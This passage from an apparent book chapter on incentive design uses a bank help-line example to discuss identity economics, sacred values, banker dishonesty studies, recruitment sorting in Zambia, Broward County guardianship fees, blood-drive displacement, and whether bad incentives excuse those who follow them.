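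If participants care about a designer's reasons, a designer might expect to influence them by announcing good ones. Cassar and Meier (2018) tested this in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* with an Italian firm that hired about 3,000 people online to write advertising slogans. Each worker had to write three slogans and could then write three more. The firm offered some workers a bonus and promised others a donation to charity. In each case, some workers had to write the extra slogans to earn the bonus or donation, while the firm would pay it regardless for others. The table shows how the share of workers who wrote more than three slogans differed from the share among those with no such offer.

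| Offer | Only for extra slogans | Regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the worker | +23 points | +9 points |
| Donation to charity | −12 points | −8 points |

Both forms of donation reduced effort. Among workers who did not care about charities, tying the donation to extra work lowered the share by 11 points compared with donating regardless. These workers had nothing to gain in either case, so the difference must come from how they saw the firm. A firm that donates only if it gets more slogans appears to want the slogans, and the workers were less satisfied with its choice.

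In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, donations to the Red Cross had raised effort well above the level without any bonus. But those workers were pressing keys for researchers, who did not stand to profit from their work. Some of the slogan writers may also have resented a donation because they would rather have had the money, which could explain why even the unconditional donation did harm.

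Participants seem to believe a stated aim when the designer backs it with a choice that somebody with a worse aim would have avoided. Any investor in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment could have called himself fair, but one who waived the fine gave up his only hold over a selfish trustee, which made his good faith easier to believe. If the bank's managers say they want useful answers while paying £1.50 a call, agents learn more from their payslips, because managers who cared only about speed could say the same thing. Wells Fargo's employees had the same reason to discount its promise to start with what customers needed, because their managers set them daily sales quotas.

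The bank could make its aim believable by paying a flat wage for difficult calls and telling agents it no longer wants them to hurry those calls. The explanation might change behaviour beyond the effect of the new wage. Without it, agents would have to guess why the managers had stopped counting, and might suspect a plan to cut their pay.

An explanation can also help when a reward has several possible meanings. The agent who received a bonus for moving to the complaints desk could not tell whether her manager thought the work unpleasant, thought her weak or had money left in his budget. If he told her that everyone who changed desks that year got the same bonus, and she could check this with colleagues, she would have little reason to think the bonus reflected his opinion of the work or of her.

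## When the motive is part of who someone is

Some people with identity-linked motives would turn down a reward even if they knew exactly why the designer was offering it. An agent on the bank's help line may keep taking long calls, however much the bank pays for short ones, because he thinks of himself as someone who doesn't hang up on customers.

An identity-linked motive can look just like enjoying the work or protecting a reputation until circumstances change. An agent who stays on the line because she enjoys solving problems will be tempted to hang up on a dull caller. One who fears what her colleagues will think will be tempted when nobody can trace the call. An agent with an identity-linked motive stays on in both cases, because he would know he had hung up.

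In *Economics and Identity*, Akerlof and Kranton (2000) built this kind of motive into economic theory. They start from social categories, such as "woman" or "professional", and from shared ideas about how people in each category should behave. Following these ideas supports a person's self-image, and going against them causes anxiety. They avoid the word "norm" because economists often assume that people obey norms only to escape punishment. They are interested in people who want to preserve their self-image, such as graduates who donate to their old university when another charity might do more good with the money.

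### Insiders and outsiders

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, applied the idea to paid work. A worker in their model tries to make this sum as large as possible:

U = ln y − e + I − t·|e* − e|

Here *y* is her pay, and the logarithm means that an extra pound matters less the more she earns. Her effort is *e*, and *e\** is the effort an ideal member of her category would make. *I* is her satisfaction from belonging to that category, and *t* measures how much it hurts her to work more or less than the ideal. Insiders identify with the firm and their ideal is to work hard, while outsiders do not identify with it and their ideal is to do as little as possible.

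Suppose an insider and an outsider each earn £100 a day on the help line. Careful work takes an effort of 0.1 and careless work takes none. If *t* is 1.5, acting against one's ideal lowers utility by 0.15. The insider works carefully without a bonus because the 0.10 she loses to effort is less than the 0.15 she would lose by working carelessly. Careful work would lower the outsider's utility by 0.25, with 0.10 from effort and 0.15 from feeling that he is giving the bank more than he should. He will work carefully only if a bonus raises his pay to at least £128.40, since ln 128.40 is 0.25 higher than ln 100.

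A bonus of £30 a day for careful work therefore changes the behaviour of the outsider but not of the insider, who takes the money and works as carefully as she did before. A manager who noticed only that she hadn't responded might think the bonus was too small.

The bank could also reward careless work, as it does in effect when it pays £1.50 for a ten-second call. The outsider is already careless. The insider would save 0.10 in effort and lose 0.15 in self-respect, so she becomes careless once it brings her more than £5.13 a day. If *t* were 5, it would take about £49, but in this model enough money always outweighs identity.

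### Why a firm might pay for loyalty

The bank usually can't see an agent's effort, but it may see a result, such as whether her customers have to ring again. Suppose she has a good day 80% of the time if she is careful and 40% if she is careless. She could earn a guaranteed £100 elsewhere for no effort, and belonging to the bank brings her no satisfaction in itself (*I* = 0). The table shows the lowest pay that would get her to work carefully.

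| Agent | Pay on a good day | Pay on a bad day | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | £145.50 | £77.88 | £131.98 |
| Neither outsider nor insider | £116.18 | £90.48 | £111.04 |
| Insider | £110.52 | £110.52 | £110.52 |

An outsider costs the bank about £21 a day more than an insider. Nearly £18 of that compensates him for acting against his ideal, and the rest compensates him for the risk that a day goes badly even when he works carefully. The difference is about £4,700 over 220 working days, so the bank could profitably spend up to that much on turning him into an insider for each year he stays. Most of the gain would come from ending his resentment, since an agent who feels neither loyal nor resentful costs only 52p a day more than an insider.

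Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to invest in identity when effort is hard to see, when high effort matters a great deal, and when people's loyalties are easy to change. They think armies meet these conditions. On their first day at West Point, the American army's academy, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off, put on a uniform and repeat a set sentence to an older cadet until they get it exactly right. Pay also differs less between officer ranks than between levels of management in companies. Akerlof and Kranton mention that this could instead be because an army can't hire senior people from outside, so it has to pay well at the bottom to attract future leaders.

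A firm can also create outsiders by accident. In 1931 the Western Electric Company put a small group of workers in a separate room to make telephone switches, and they settled on a norm of two a day. When an inspector became strict with them, they disrupted his work and stopped keeping to their norm, so the company transferred him. But workers can be loyal to their workmates without being loyal to the firm. In a Chicago machine shop, workers on piece rates helped one another get round the rules and made sure that nobody earned more than 140% of base pay.

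### Money for things people hold sacred

In Akerlof and Kranton's formula, extra money for an act can only make it more attractive. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, found offers that seemed to do the opposite. They put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed the concessions in these deals, but some said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify them. These people, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four fifths of the refugees.

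Each person read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, a third of the students read that Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem and get their own state. Another third read that Israel would also pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The rest read that Israel would formally declare that it was giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

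The money made the other students less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, but it made the absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violence. The settlers showed the same pattern. Symbolic concessions by the other side softened the absolutists, although the concessions involved no money and did not seem to make people more confident that the deals would work. Among absolutist students, the concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

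To explain this, the formula needs another term, because taking money for something sacred is itself a betrayal. Suppose an absolutist would lose 5 units of self-respect by giving up Jerusalem and another 2 by taking money for it, and the money is worth 1 to him. The deal leaves him 5 worse off without the money and 6 worse off with it.

The students may have been reacting to Israel's apparent opinion of them, since the money would have come from Israel. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the settlers' deals the money would have come from the United States. More seriously, the researchers recorded feelings and opinions about imaginary deals, which people could express without giving anything up. Each experiment also compared one offer with none, so nobody knows whether a larger sum would have caused more anger or less. Scott Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) writes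 that such offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, but that evidence is also what people said.

Choices about real jobs are better evidence. Oh (2023), in *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, offered labourers in rural India jobs linked to particular castes, the ranked hereditary groups of Indian society. Workers were less willing to accept jobs linked to a caste other than their own, especially a lower one, than comparable jobs with no such link. They gave up large payments to avoid these jobs, even when they decided in private. According to an American Economic Association summary, almost half would forgo ten times their daily wage, or roughly a month's income, to avoid ten minutes on a task that did not match their caste. Some may have feared that others would find out, but privacy makes it harder to explain the refusals by concern for reputation alone.

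### Reminding bankers of their job

An identity can also work against a designer's aim. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested whether bank employees cheat more when they think of themselves as bankers. Of 128 employees of a large international bank, some were chosen at random to answer seven questions about their work, and the others answered questions about topics such as television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but only to people who did at least as well as a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study. Nobody could tell which individuals were lying, but an honest group should report about 50% wins.

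The researchers repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries and 222 students. They asked the first group about their own jobs and the students about banking. The table shows the share of winning tosses each group reported. The figures for people outside banking come from the study's supplementary material, as quoted by Collins (2022) in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*.

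| Group | After unrelated questions | After questions about their job or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| People in other industries | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students | 57.9% | 56.4% |

Both groups of bankers could gain the same amount by lying, so Cohn and colleagues attributed the difference to the norms of banking, which the questions had brought to mind. They estimated that 26% of the bankers who had answered questions about work cheated. But a rise of 6.6 points among 61 people is only about 40 extra wins, which eight people could produce by each claiming ten wins instead of their actual five.

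Collins also points out that the bankers who answered unrelated questions were the only honest group in the table. The figures could equally mean that bankers are more honest than other people except when reminded of their work. He believes neither conclusion and thinks the result is noise.

Later attempts to find the effect elsewhere have failed. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the same task with 1,282 people on three continents, including 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia Pacific. The bankers cheated a little, but they did not cheat significantly more after questions about work. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, but only two commercial banks took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Banks that suspected they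 had a problem probably stayed away. Cohn and colleagues objected that a third of the new participants had heard of their study, and that banks that trade and invest may have a different culture.

*Bad bankers no more?* (Huber and Huber, 2020) found that 415 finance professionals were more honest when the instructions described a financial situation than when they described an abstract one. According to a University of Zurich summary of the original study, its result could not be generalized to the whole industry. The evidence that thinking about work makes bankers cheat is therefore weak. But working in a bank might still change people because, as Collins notes, months among colleagues influence them much more than a few questions do.

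### Who applies for the job

A firm doesn't have to change people's motives if it can attract people who already have the ones it wants. This kind of sorting brought in and kept faster fitters at Safelite, but officials in Zambia worried that it would bring in people who cared less about others.

In 2010 the Zambian government began recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. They would be civil servants with a chance of promotion, and officials feared that advertising this would put off people who wanted to help their neighbours. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) randomly divided the 48 districts into two groups. The recruitment posters did not mention pay. In one group they asked "Want to serve your community?", and in the other they urged people to "gain skills and boost your career".

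Everyone the government hired then trained together for a year and heard the same facts about promotion, so later differences in performance should come from who they were rather than what the job offered. To check this, the researchers asked recruits to divide 50 beans among cards naming the job's benefits. On arrival, recruits from the districts with career posters put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others. After the training, there was no significant difference.

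The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented on average but, as officials had feared, less concerned for others. However, the most talented applicants in the career districts cared about others as much as those in the other districts, and the selection panels mostly chose talented people. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight fell by a quarter.

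Talent and concern for others can go together. Suppose a job is worth 10 to anyone, plus up to 5 to a person who enjoys helping others. Someone who could get 14 elsewhere applies only if helping is worth more than 4 to her, and someone who could get 17 never applies. If the prospect of promotion adds 3, the person with 14 elsewhere applies if helping is worth more than 1 to her, so the average applicant cares less. But the person who could get 17 now applies if helping is worth more than 4 to her. A panel that picks the ablest applicant then gets somebody more able who cares just as much as the people who applied before.

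The career posters also invited people to become a "highly trained member of Zambia's health care system", so we can't tell the appeal of promotion from the appeal of being a health professional. Good jobs were also scarce, since just over half of the people qualified to apply were out of work or working unpaid. Ashraf and colleagues cite two studies of higher pay. In one, higher salaries for civil service jobs attracted better-qualified applicants who cared just as much about others. In the other, by Deserranno (2019), the expectation of higher earnings discouraged caring people from applying for a charity job that combined selling with health work.

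### The reply that identity is one more incentive

An economist could say that none of this threatens the incentive-based account. People refuse money when accepting it would leave them worse off, and losing self-respect can do that just as losing money can. Akerlof and Kranton largely agree. They put identity in the same formula as pay, and they concede that insiders need smaller bonuses simply because they mind the effort less. The only new part is that this difference comes from identity. *“Identity Economics” by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton* (2010), a review of their later book, explains how the approach can treat even self-destructive behaviour in excluded communities as a person's best response to a bad situation.

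This is a reasonable way to use the word "incentive", but it can make the account impossible to refute. Suppose a bonus of £30 fails, and the economist says that the agent's self-respect must be worth more than £30 to her. If the bonus had succeeded, he would have said that her self-respect was worth less. He infers its value from the behaviour he is trying to explain, so no behaviour could prove him wrong. He also could not have told the manager in advance whether the bonus would work.

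Akerlof and Kranton's examples are hard to use as a test of their model. Mike, a steelworker, hates his job and works hard because he fears unemployment, so he fits the model as an outsider. Shirley, a photocopying worker, is proud of her company and keeps her temper with a rude lawyer, so she fits as an insider. Akerlof and Kranton write that workers in every study of working life they read either identified with their jobs or were frustrated. But they had no separate measure of identity for Mike or Shirley, and either would have fitted the model under the other label if they had behaved differently. The model's predictions about pay are also loose, because loyalty can make bonuses either less necessary or more effective. The model is compatible with both flat pay in the army and piece rates at Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer with unusually committed workers.

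Even a clear group norm may have an explanation other than identity. The Chicago machinists may have kept their earnings below 140% of base pay because of who they were, or because they feared that higher earnings would bring an investigation and lower piece rates. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that such behaviour looks the same as self-interested cooperation among people who expect to keep dealing with one another. They prefer the identity explanation because of how the workers described their feelings.

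A testable version of the theory has to state in advance who has the identity, what it requires of them and which response would count against the theory. Ginges and colleagues came close to doing this. They identified absolutists by asking whether any benefit could justify the concession, not by how people reacted to the money, and predicted that money would increase this group's opposition. If money had reduced opposition among the absolutists as well, the prediction would have failed.

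Before announcing a bonus for short calls, the bank could likewise ask agents whether they would ever cut off a customer who still needed help. The identity account predicts that those who say "never" will respond less to the bonus than the others. If they rush their calls just as much, either the question did not measure their identity or their identity did not restrain them. The economist can't defend the theory by deciding afterwards that they were outsiders.

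### Identity or too small a reward?

Suppose the bank offers agents £1 for each caller they persuade to take out a loan, and hardly anyone tries. The bonus may be too small, as the managers may conclude. Agents may also see themselves as people who help customers rather than sell to them, fear that colleagues will despise them for selling, or be bad at it. The table shows how small trials could help to tell these explanations apart.

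| Why few agents sell loans | Bank offers £20 instead | Bank offers £1 for a neutral task of the same length | Bank keeps the bonus secret from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 is too little | Many more sell | Few accept | No change |
| Selling conflicts with their identity | Little change, or fewer sell | Most accept | Little change |
| They fear colleagues' opinions | Some more sell | Most accept | More sell |
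| They are bad at selling | Little change | Most accept | No change |

Oh's experiment includes most of these comparisons. Refusals continued at ten times the daily wage, were more common for caste-linked tasks than for control tasks, and persisted in private. It would be hard to attribute all three results to too small a reward.

The trials in the table don't show whether an agent is principled or incompetent. The bank could separate the two by paying for each loan an agent mentions, whether or not the caller takes it. An agent who can't sell would then earn the bonus, while one who objects to selling still wouldn't mention loans. The bank should also compare the refusals with what agents said about their work before the bonus existed. If agents who described themselves as the customers' advocates refuse no more often than the rest, identity is probably not the reason.

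A bonus can also fail because people already do what it rewards, as the insider did when the bank offered £30 for careful work. To detect this, the bank needs to know how carefully each agent worked before the offer, because the team average can hide a few insiders who never change among many outsiders who do.

None of these trials can show that an agent would refuse however much it was offered. A designer rarely needs to know that, since no bank will pay a month's wages for ten minutes' work. If agents refuse because they see themselves as helpers, changing what the bank asks of them would probably be cheaper than offering more money. For example, the bank could have them mention loans only to callers who ask about borrowing.

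## How to reach a verdict from behaviour

The bank can use small trials to learn why its agents refuse to sell loans. To decide whether to keep a rule, the managers also need to know what it changed, so they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual). They have to look for behaviour that nobody measured, gains that came at someone else's expense, effects that appear after the reward ends, and changes in who took part.

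### A fee for finding people incapable

In Broward County, Florida, a court could declare an elderly or disabled person unable to manage their own affairs. As Kerr describes it, the court first appointed three experts to examine the person. Psychiatrists earned $325 if they judged the person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. The court-appointed lawyers who defended these people earned $325 if they lost and $175 if they won. Of the 598 cases that began and finished in 1993, 570 (95%) ended in a finding of incapacity.

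The figure doesn't show that the fees were responsible, even though it probably surprises nobody, as Kerr suggests. Whether they were depends on how many people the courts would have found incapacitated under flat fees, and Kerr gives no comparison. The table shows what the fees would have added under four assumptions.

| Share found incapacitated with flat fees | Findings of incapacity with flat fees | Extra findings due to the fees | Extra percentage points |
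|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 568 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 538 | 32 | 5 |
| 70% | 419 | 151 | 25 |
| 50% | 299 | 271 | 45 |

The 95% figure fits every row. *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025), a report by OPPAGA, the state legislature's research office, explains that adults under guardianship lose the right to decide what medical care to have, how to spend their money and where to live, so even 32 extra findings would matter.

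We might expect a high share even with flat fees, because people may mostly go to court about those who clearly cannot cope. The Miami Herald gave the example of a comatose patient with no relatives to consent to treatment, and quoted a social work director at a Miami hospital who said it had always avoided guardianship "at all costs". If other institutions were as reluctant, most cases that reached the examiners would have been obvious.

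Examiners may also lean towards a finding of incapacity whatever they earn. Kerr argues that doctors would rather call a healthy person sick than miss an illness, since a missed illness can bring guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit. Similarly, an examiner might be blamed if a person he had called competent was later robbed, whereas a person who wrongly loses their rights is in a poor position to complain. Dr Cesar Hernandez, a psychiatrist who worked for the Broward courts, told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that he cared most about whether the person could be victimised and whether a guardian would help. Someone who thinks this way would probably recommend many guardians even if paid a flat fee.

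The strength of the incentive depends on whose decision set the fee, which Kerr leaves unclear. He writes that the experts earned more if the person "is ruled to be incompetent", but then that psychiatrists earned more if they themselves judged the person incapacitated. If the fee depended on the psychiatrist's own opinion, a finding of incapacity always earned him an extra $200. If it depended on the court's ruling, and the court followed the majority of the three experts, his opinion affected his fee only when the other two disagreed. If they disagreed in one case out of five, a finding of incapacity earned him an extra $40 on average.

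The county could have looked for the missing figure by comparing Broward with a county that paid flat fees, though the two might have had different kinds of cases. It could have switched Broward to flat fees and compared the same courts before and after, which would have worked as long as nothing else changed. The best method would have been to pay a flat fee in a random half of the cases. The county could also have sent a random sample of people to new examiners who earned a flat fee and didn't know the original finding, much as Chicago's officials retested suspicious classes. But the new examiners might have leaned towards guardianship as the old ones did.

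### Behaviour the figures leave out

The 598 cases exclude any that began in 1993 and ran into the next year. Disputed cases probably take longer and are more likely to end in a finding of competence, so 95% may be too high even as a description of what the courts decided.

The figures also don't measure how carefully anyone worked. The Los Angeles Times found that medical examinations in guardianship cases were often perfunctory, with diagnoses as brief as "forgetful" or "diabetes". A lawyer who earned $150 more by losing might have asked fewer questions in court, and the figures wouldn't show it. Changing only the experts' fees would have left the lawyers' incentive in place.

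Hidden behaviour can make the measured result look better. Kerr mentions an American rule that lets employees who report a fraud collect up to 30% of the amount, without a stated limit. Suppose a fraud takes $100,000 a month. An employee who reports it after two months can collect up to $60,000, and one who waits a year up to $360,000. If officials judge the rule by the total value of the frauds it exposes, the employee who waited appears to have done six times as much good. Kerr gives no evidence that employees do wait, and anyone who does risks a colleague reporting the fraud first. Officials could check by recording how long each employee had known about the fraud.

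A designer can't measure everything, but a small random sample can reveal a good deal. If the bank's agents were hanging up on 5% of callers, a manager who listened to 60 randomly chosen calls would have a 95% chance of hearing at least one hang-up. The agents must not know which calls she will choose, or they will be careful only with those.

### Gains taken from somewhere else

An incentive can raise a result in one place by lowering it in another. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, as in other studies of actual donors. But a substantial share of the increase came from donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, and this displacement grew with the value of the reward.

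According to IZA World of Labor, the researchers could detect this because only some of the drives in northern Ohio offered rewards at any given time, so they could see what happened at the drives nearby. Donors also shifted their donations to periods when rewards were on offer.

Suppose two neighbouring drives normally collect 100 donations each. One month, one drive gives every donor a $10 gift card and collects 130 donations, at a total cost of $1,300, while the other collects 88. The next month, neither offers anything, and together they collect 194 instead of 200 because six people had given early.

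| Comparison | Apparent gain | Cost of each extra donation |
|---|---|---|
| The drive with gift cards and its neighbour | 42 | $31 |
| The drive with gift cards and its usual total | 30 | $43 |
| Both drives and their usual total | 18 | $72 |
| Both drives over two months and their usual total | 12 | $108 |

Comparing a drive that offers rewards with a neighbouring drive that doesn't gives the most misleading result, because each donor who switches drives counts twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. Choosing the drives at random would not solve this, because donors could still move between them. The researcher has to compare areas that are too far apart for donors to switch, or add up results over the whole area and a long enough period.

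Displacing donors from a neighbouring drive can help patients even if total donations stay the same, if that drive had more blood than it could use. Whether it helps depends on where blood is scarce, which we can't tell from a count of donations.

People can also move money or effort between good causes. In July and August 2014, the Ice Bucket Challenge raised $100 million for an American charity that fights the disease ALS, about 3,500% more than the charity had collected a year earlier. IZA World of Labor cites a survey by Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages donations, in which donors said they would otherwise have given about half the amount to other causes. If that was true of the Challenge, other charities lost about $50 million. But the survey recorded only donors' own estimates, which may be wrong.

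### Who took part, and for how long

A reward may affect behaviour even after it ends. Suppose a bonus on the help line leads agents to solve ten extra problems a week for twelve weeks, but once it stops they are less willing to help and solve three fewer a week than before it began. The bank is 120 problems ahead when the bonus ends, but over the next year it loses 156 and ends up 36 behind. A manager who stopped counting in week twelve would call the scheme a success. Incentives often do no such lasting damage, but to find out, the bank has to keep measuring after the bonus ends, as the researchers in Haifa did with late parents.

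Some of the reward will go to people who would have acted anyway. Italy has given blood donors a day off work at the government's expense. According to IZA World of Labor, the extra blood may not have been worth the cost of rewarding everyone, including people who already gave.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes the blog Experimental History, makes a similar complaint about America's Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The Act was meant to encourage companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, but companies obtained its tax breaks and other privileges for drugs that would have been profitable anyway. Seven of the ten bestselling drugs in 2014 had "orphan" status. A count of orphan drugs therefore exaggerates what the Act achieved. However, Mastroianni hasn't shown that the Act failed, because he doesn't estimate how many useful drugs would not exist without it.

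He also gives an example of how much the choice of participants can affect an average. Wisconsin's average on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, was 1236 out of 1600, against 970 in neighbouring Illinois. But only 2% of Wisconsin's pupils took the exam, mostly high achievers applying to selective colleges, compared with 96% in Illinois. If a state rewarded its schools for a high average, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to keep weaker pupils from taking the exam. To guard against this, an evaluator should follow everyone present before the rule began, including those who later left, and report newcomers' results separately.

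### Judging before launch and after it

Managers have to decide whether to launch a scheme before they can have any of this evidence. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* that it is sometimes fairer to judge a decision by the results a person could reasonably have expected than by the actual results. He uses "good intentions" to mean trying to choose the option with the best expected result, which is more demanding than meaning well.

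Tomasik's example is a fair coin. If it lands heads, one more chicken spends its life on a factory farm, and if it lands tails, two chickens are spared that life. A toss spares half a chicken on average (½ × 2 − ½ × 1), so someone who wants to reduce suffering should toss the coin, and should not be discouraged if it lands heads. A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. He cites Noam Chomsky's view that the leaders who caused the Cuban missile crisis deserve blame even though no nuclear war followed.

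Tomasik thinks expected results are the better standard when people know a lot in advance, when they can try something only once or a few times, and when failure would be disastrous. Actual results are better for small, frequent actions whose failures do little harm. A bonus on a help line is close to the second kind, since the bank gets new evidence every day and can cancel the bonus within a week. A government that changes how courts decide who keeps their legal rights can't rely on trial and error in the same way, because each mistake harms the people who lose their rights.

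In most cases the designer needs both. Tomasik suggests starting from what past experience says and updating gradually, as some computer programs do when they learn from rewards. The rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (observed result − old estimate)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest result. Suppose two managers each expect a bonus to gain their bank £10,000 a month, and in the first month it loses £20,000. If many banks have used the first manager's bonus successfully, she might choose an *a* of 0.1, and her estimate falls to £7,000. If nobody has tried the second manager's bonus before, she might choose 0.5, and her estimate falls to −£5,000. The first manager should keep the bonus for now, and the second should stop it. If the losses continue at the same rate, the first manager's estimate also falls below zero in the fourth month.

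A manager may therefore have been right to launch a bonus, provided her forecast was honest, and still be wrong to keep it once the evidence weighs against it. Tomasik warns that people can adjust their beliefs to reach the conclusion they want, and he doesn't count that as having good intentions. Since forecasters tend to overestimate the size of effects, a careful manager would also have lowered her estimate of the gain before deciding.

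If the bank judged its managers only by results, it would discourage worthwhile risks. Tomasik observes that many people would prefer a guaranteed salary of $90,000 to one that could be anywhere from $50,000 to $150,000, although the second averages $100,000. Most companies therefore judge employees partly on effort and partly on results. But effort is hard to observe, and a manager whose schemes keep failing is probably a poor judge of schemes, however hard she works.

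The people best placed to evaluate a scheme often have reasons not to. Kerr points out that the department introducing a training or management programme is usually the one that would have to evaluate it. After persuading senior managers to spend the money, its staff prefer to collect success stories, and consultants want such stories to show their next client. The bank could ask somebody who gains nothing from the bonus to evaluate it, and agree before the launch on what would count as failure.

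### What the stated aim is still for

The bank cannot judge whether a change is good from measurements alone. Suppose a new rule cuts the average wait on the help line by two minutes but raises the share of customers who have to ring again from 10% to 15%. Whether this is a success depends on what the help line is for. Its stated aim is to give quick and useful answers, so an evaluator should look at both numbers, but the aim doesn't specify how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one unsolved problem. The managers should decide that before they see the results, or they will be tempted to favour whichever number improved.

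Florida's procedure is meant to protect people who can't make their own decisions while taking rights only from those people, and this aim changes what an evaluator should look for. A finding of incapacity is a success if it is correct and a serious failure if it is not, so neither a high nor a low share of such findings is good in itself. Even if a randomized trial showed that flat fees reduced the share from 95% to 80%, the county would still have to find out whether examiners had stopped taking rights from capable people or started leaving vulnerable people without help.

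The stated aim also helps predict which faults a designer will eventually repair. In *Ehrlich v. Karen Severson, M.D.* (2008), Gladys Ehrlich had defeated an attempt to put her under guardianship, but a judge ordered her to pay the fees of the people who had examined her. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal acknowledged that examiners' fees should not depend on the outcome, but agreed with Ehrlich that the law did not make her responsible for them.

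Unequal fees could have arisen in this case without anyone wanting more findings of incapacity. Under the state's present law, Florida Statutes' *Procedures to determine incapacity* (2024), a guardian pays the examiners from the person's property, if there is any. If the court rejects the petition, there is no guardian, and the fees have to come from public funds. A county trying to save public money might offer less in those cases and so accidentally reward findings of incapacity. This is only one possible explanation, because Kerr does not say why Broward's fees differed.

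Some Florida courts now pay examiners in ways that fit the principle better. The Sixth Judicial Circuit pays doctors and psychologists a flat $350 for each guardianship evaluation. The Thirteenth Judicial Circuit (2024) pays psychiatrists $350 when the court dismisses or denies a petition. When the court appoints a guardian for someone who can afford to pay, the judge sets the fee, so the amounts could still differ. Neither circuit covers Broward, and we can't tell from their fee schedules whether the findings changed. But someone who believed the courts' stated aim would have expected this kind of repair.

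### Whether incentives excuse the people who follow them

A Broward psychiatrist who knew a woman was competent but signed for $325 anyway might have said the county should not have set such fees. He would have been right about the fees, but would that excuse him?

In his 2018 essay *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni objects to colleagues who admit to bad practices and then blame the incentives. Some reanalyse their data until a result looks statistically significant (p-hacking), and others leave out studies that didn't work. They say that journals and hiring committees reward the resulting papers. Yarkoni agrees that the incentives are bad but denies that scientists are helpless against them.

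Yarkoni points out that the same excuse could be used to justify almost anything. When the psychologist Diederik Stapel confessed to inventing the data behind more than 50 publications, he blamed the pressure to publish. Yarkoni had never heard a colleague accept this explanation, since they faced the same pressure and didn't invent data. He argues that if they can resist committing fraud, they can also resist cutting smaller corners. He adds that when they win jobs by cutting corners, they take them from more careful scientists.

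Yarkoni doubts that the rewards for cutting corners are as large as people think. He guesses that a graduate student who does so might raise her chance of a permanent research job from 7% to 11%. On those numbers, 89 out of 100 such students would still not get the job. If all 100 cut corners and there were still only seven jobs, their average chance would stay at 7% and the research would be worse. He has also heard at least half a dozen people promise to do better once they were established, and as far as he knows none of them did so in any meaningful way.

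On the web forum LessWrong, in a thread headed *Tal Yarkoni*, a member named Rohin replied to the essay by accusing Yarkoni of demanding data from others while offering none himself. Rohin suggested that for people who do become professors, following the incentives might have raised their chances from 20% to 80%. These figures are also guesses. A few extra papers might help a strong candidate much more than the average student, but neither man knows how much more.

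An early-career researcher who commented on Yarkoni's site had better evidence. Funders publicly encourage scientists to share their data, the researcher wrote, but the guidelines for judging applications give no credit for it. Between 50% and 85% of an applicant's score depended on the number of papers and the prestige of the journals. The researcher also reported getting into trouble with a boss for refusing to p-hack. That doesn't make p-hacking right, but it shows that scientists who fear the consequences of refusing are not always imagining them.

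Rohin's main objection was that there are too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all. He thinks people should go along with most of them and fight in only a few areas. He did not mean that scientists may fake data or deliberately p-hack, which he said was not normal practice. Yarkoni disagrees with him and thinks scientists have a duty to resist bad incentives in their own work, because taxpayers pay them to be honest. Another forum member took a middle position and argued that people can ignore many bad incentives, but not in institutions whose purpose is to find the truth.

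Yarkoni's view seems stronger when the rule asks people to do the opposite of what others rely on them for. A patient can't check a doctor's diagnosis, and a reader usually can't check how many analyses a scientist tried. Similarly, a person's freedom depended on the Broward psychiatrist's opinion. What people would lose by refusing also matters. Giving up $200 would not have ended the psychiatrist's career, whereas many Wells Fargo employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their targets. Such a threat does not make forging a signature acceptable, but it shifts part of the blame from the employees to the managers who made the threat.

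### Replacing people or changing the rule

Mastroianni agrees with Yarkoni, whom he credits as an inspiration. In Experimental History's *Incentives are for losers*, he calls bad incentives "an excuse that should be an indictment". In his earlier essay, he argues that strengthening an incentive attracts the people who care most about the reward and are most willing to exploit the rule. On this view, bad incentives mainly allow bad people to succeed, rather than turning good people bad.

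Sorting of this kind can make a workplace much worse without changing anyone. Suppose 20 of a branch's 100 bankers are willing to open fake accounts. Each year three eighths of the honest bankers resign or are fired for missing targets, while none of the dishonest ones leave, and 20% of the replacements are willing to cheat. The branch has 26 dishonest bankers after one year, about 32 after two and about 37 after three.

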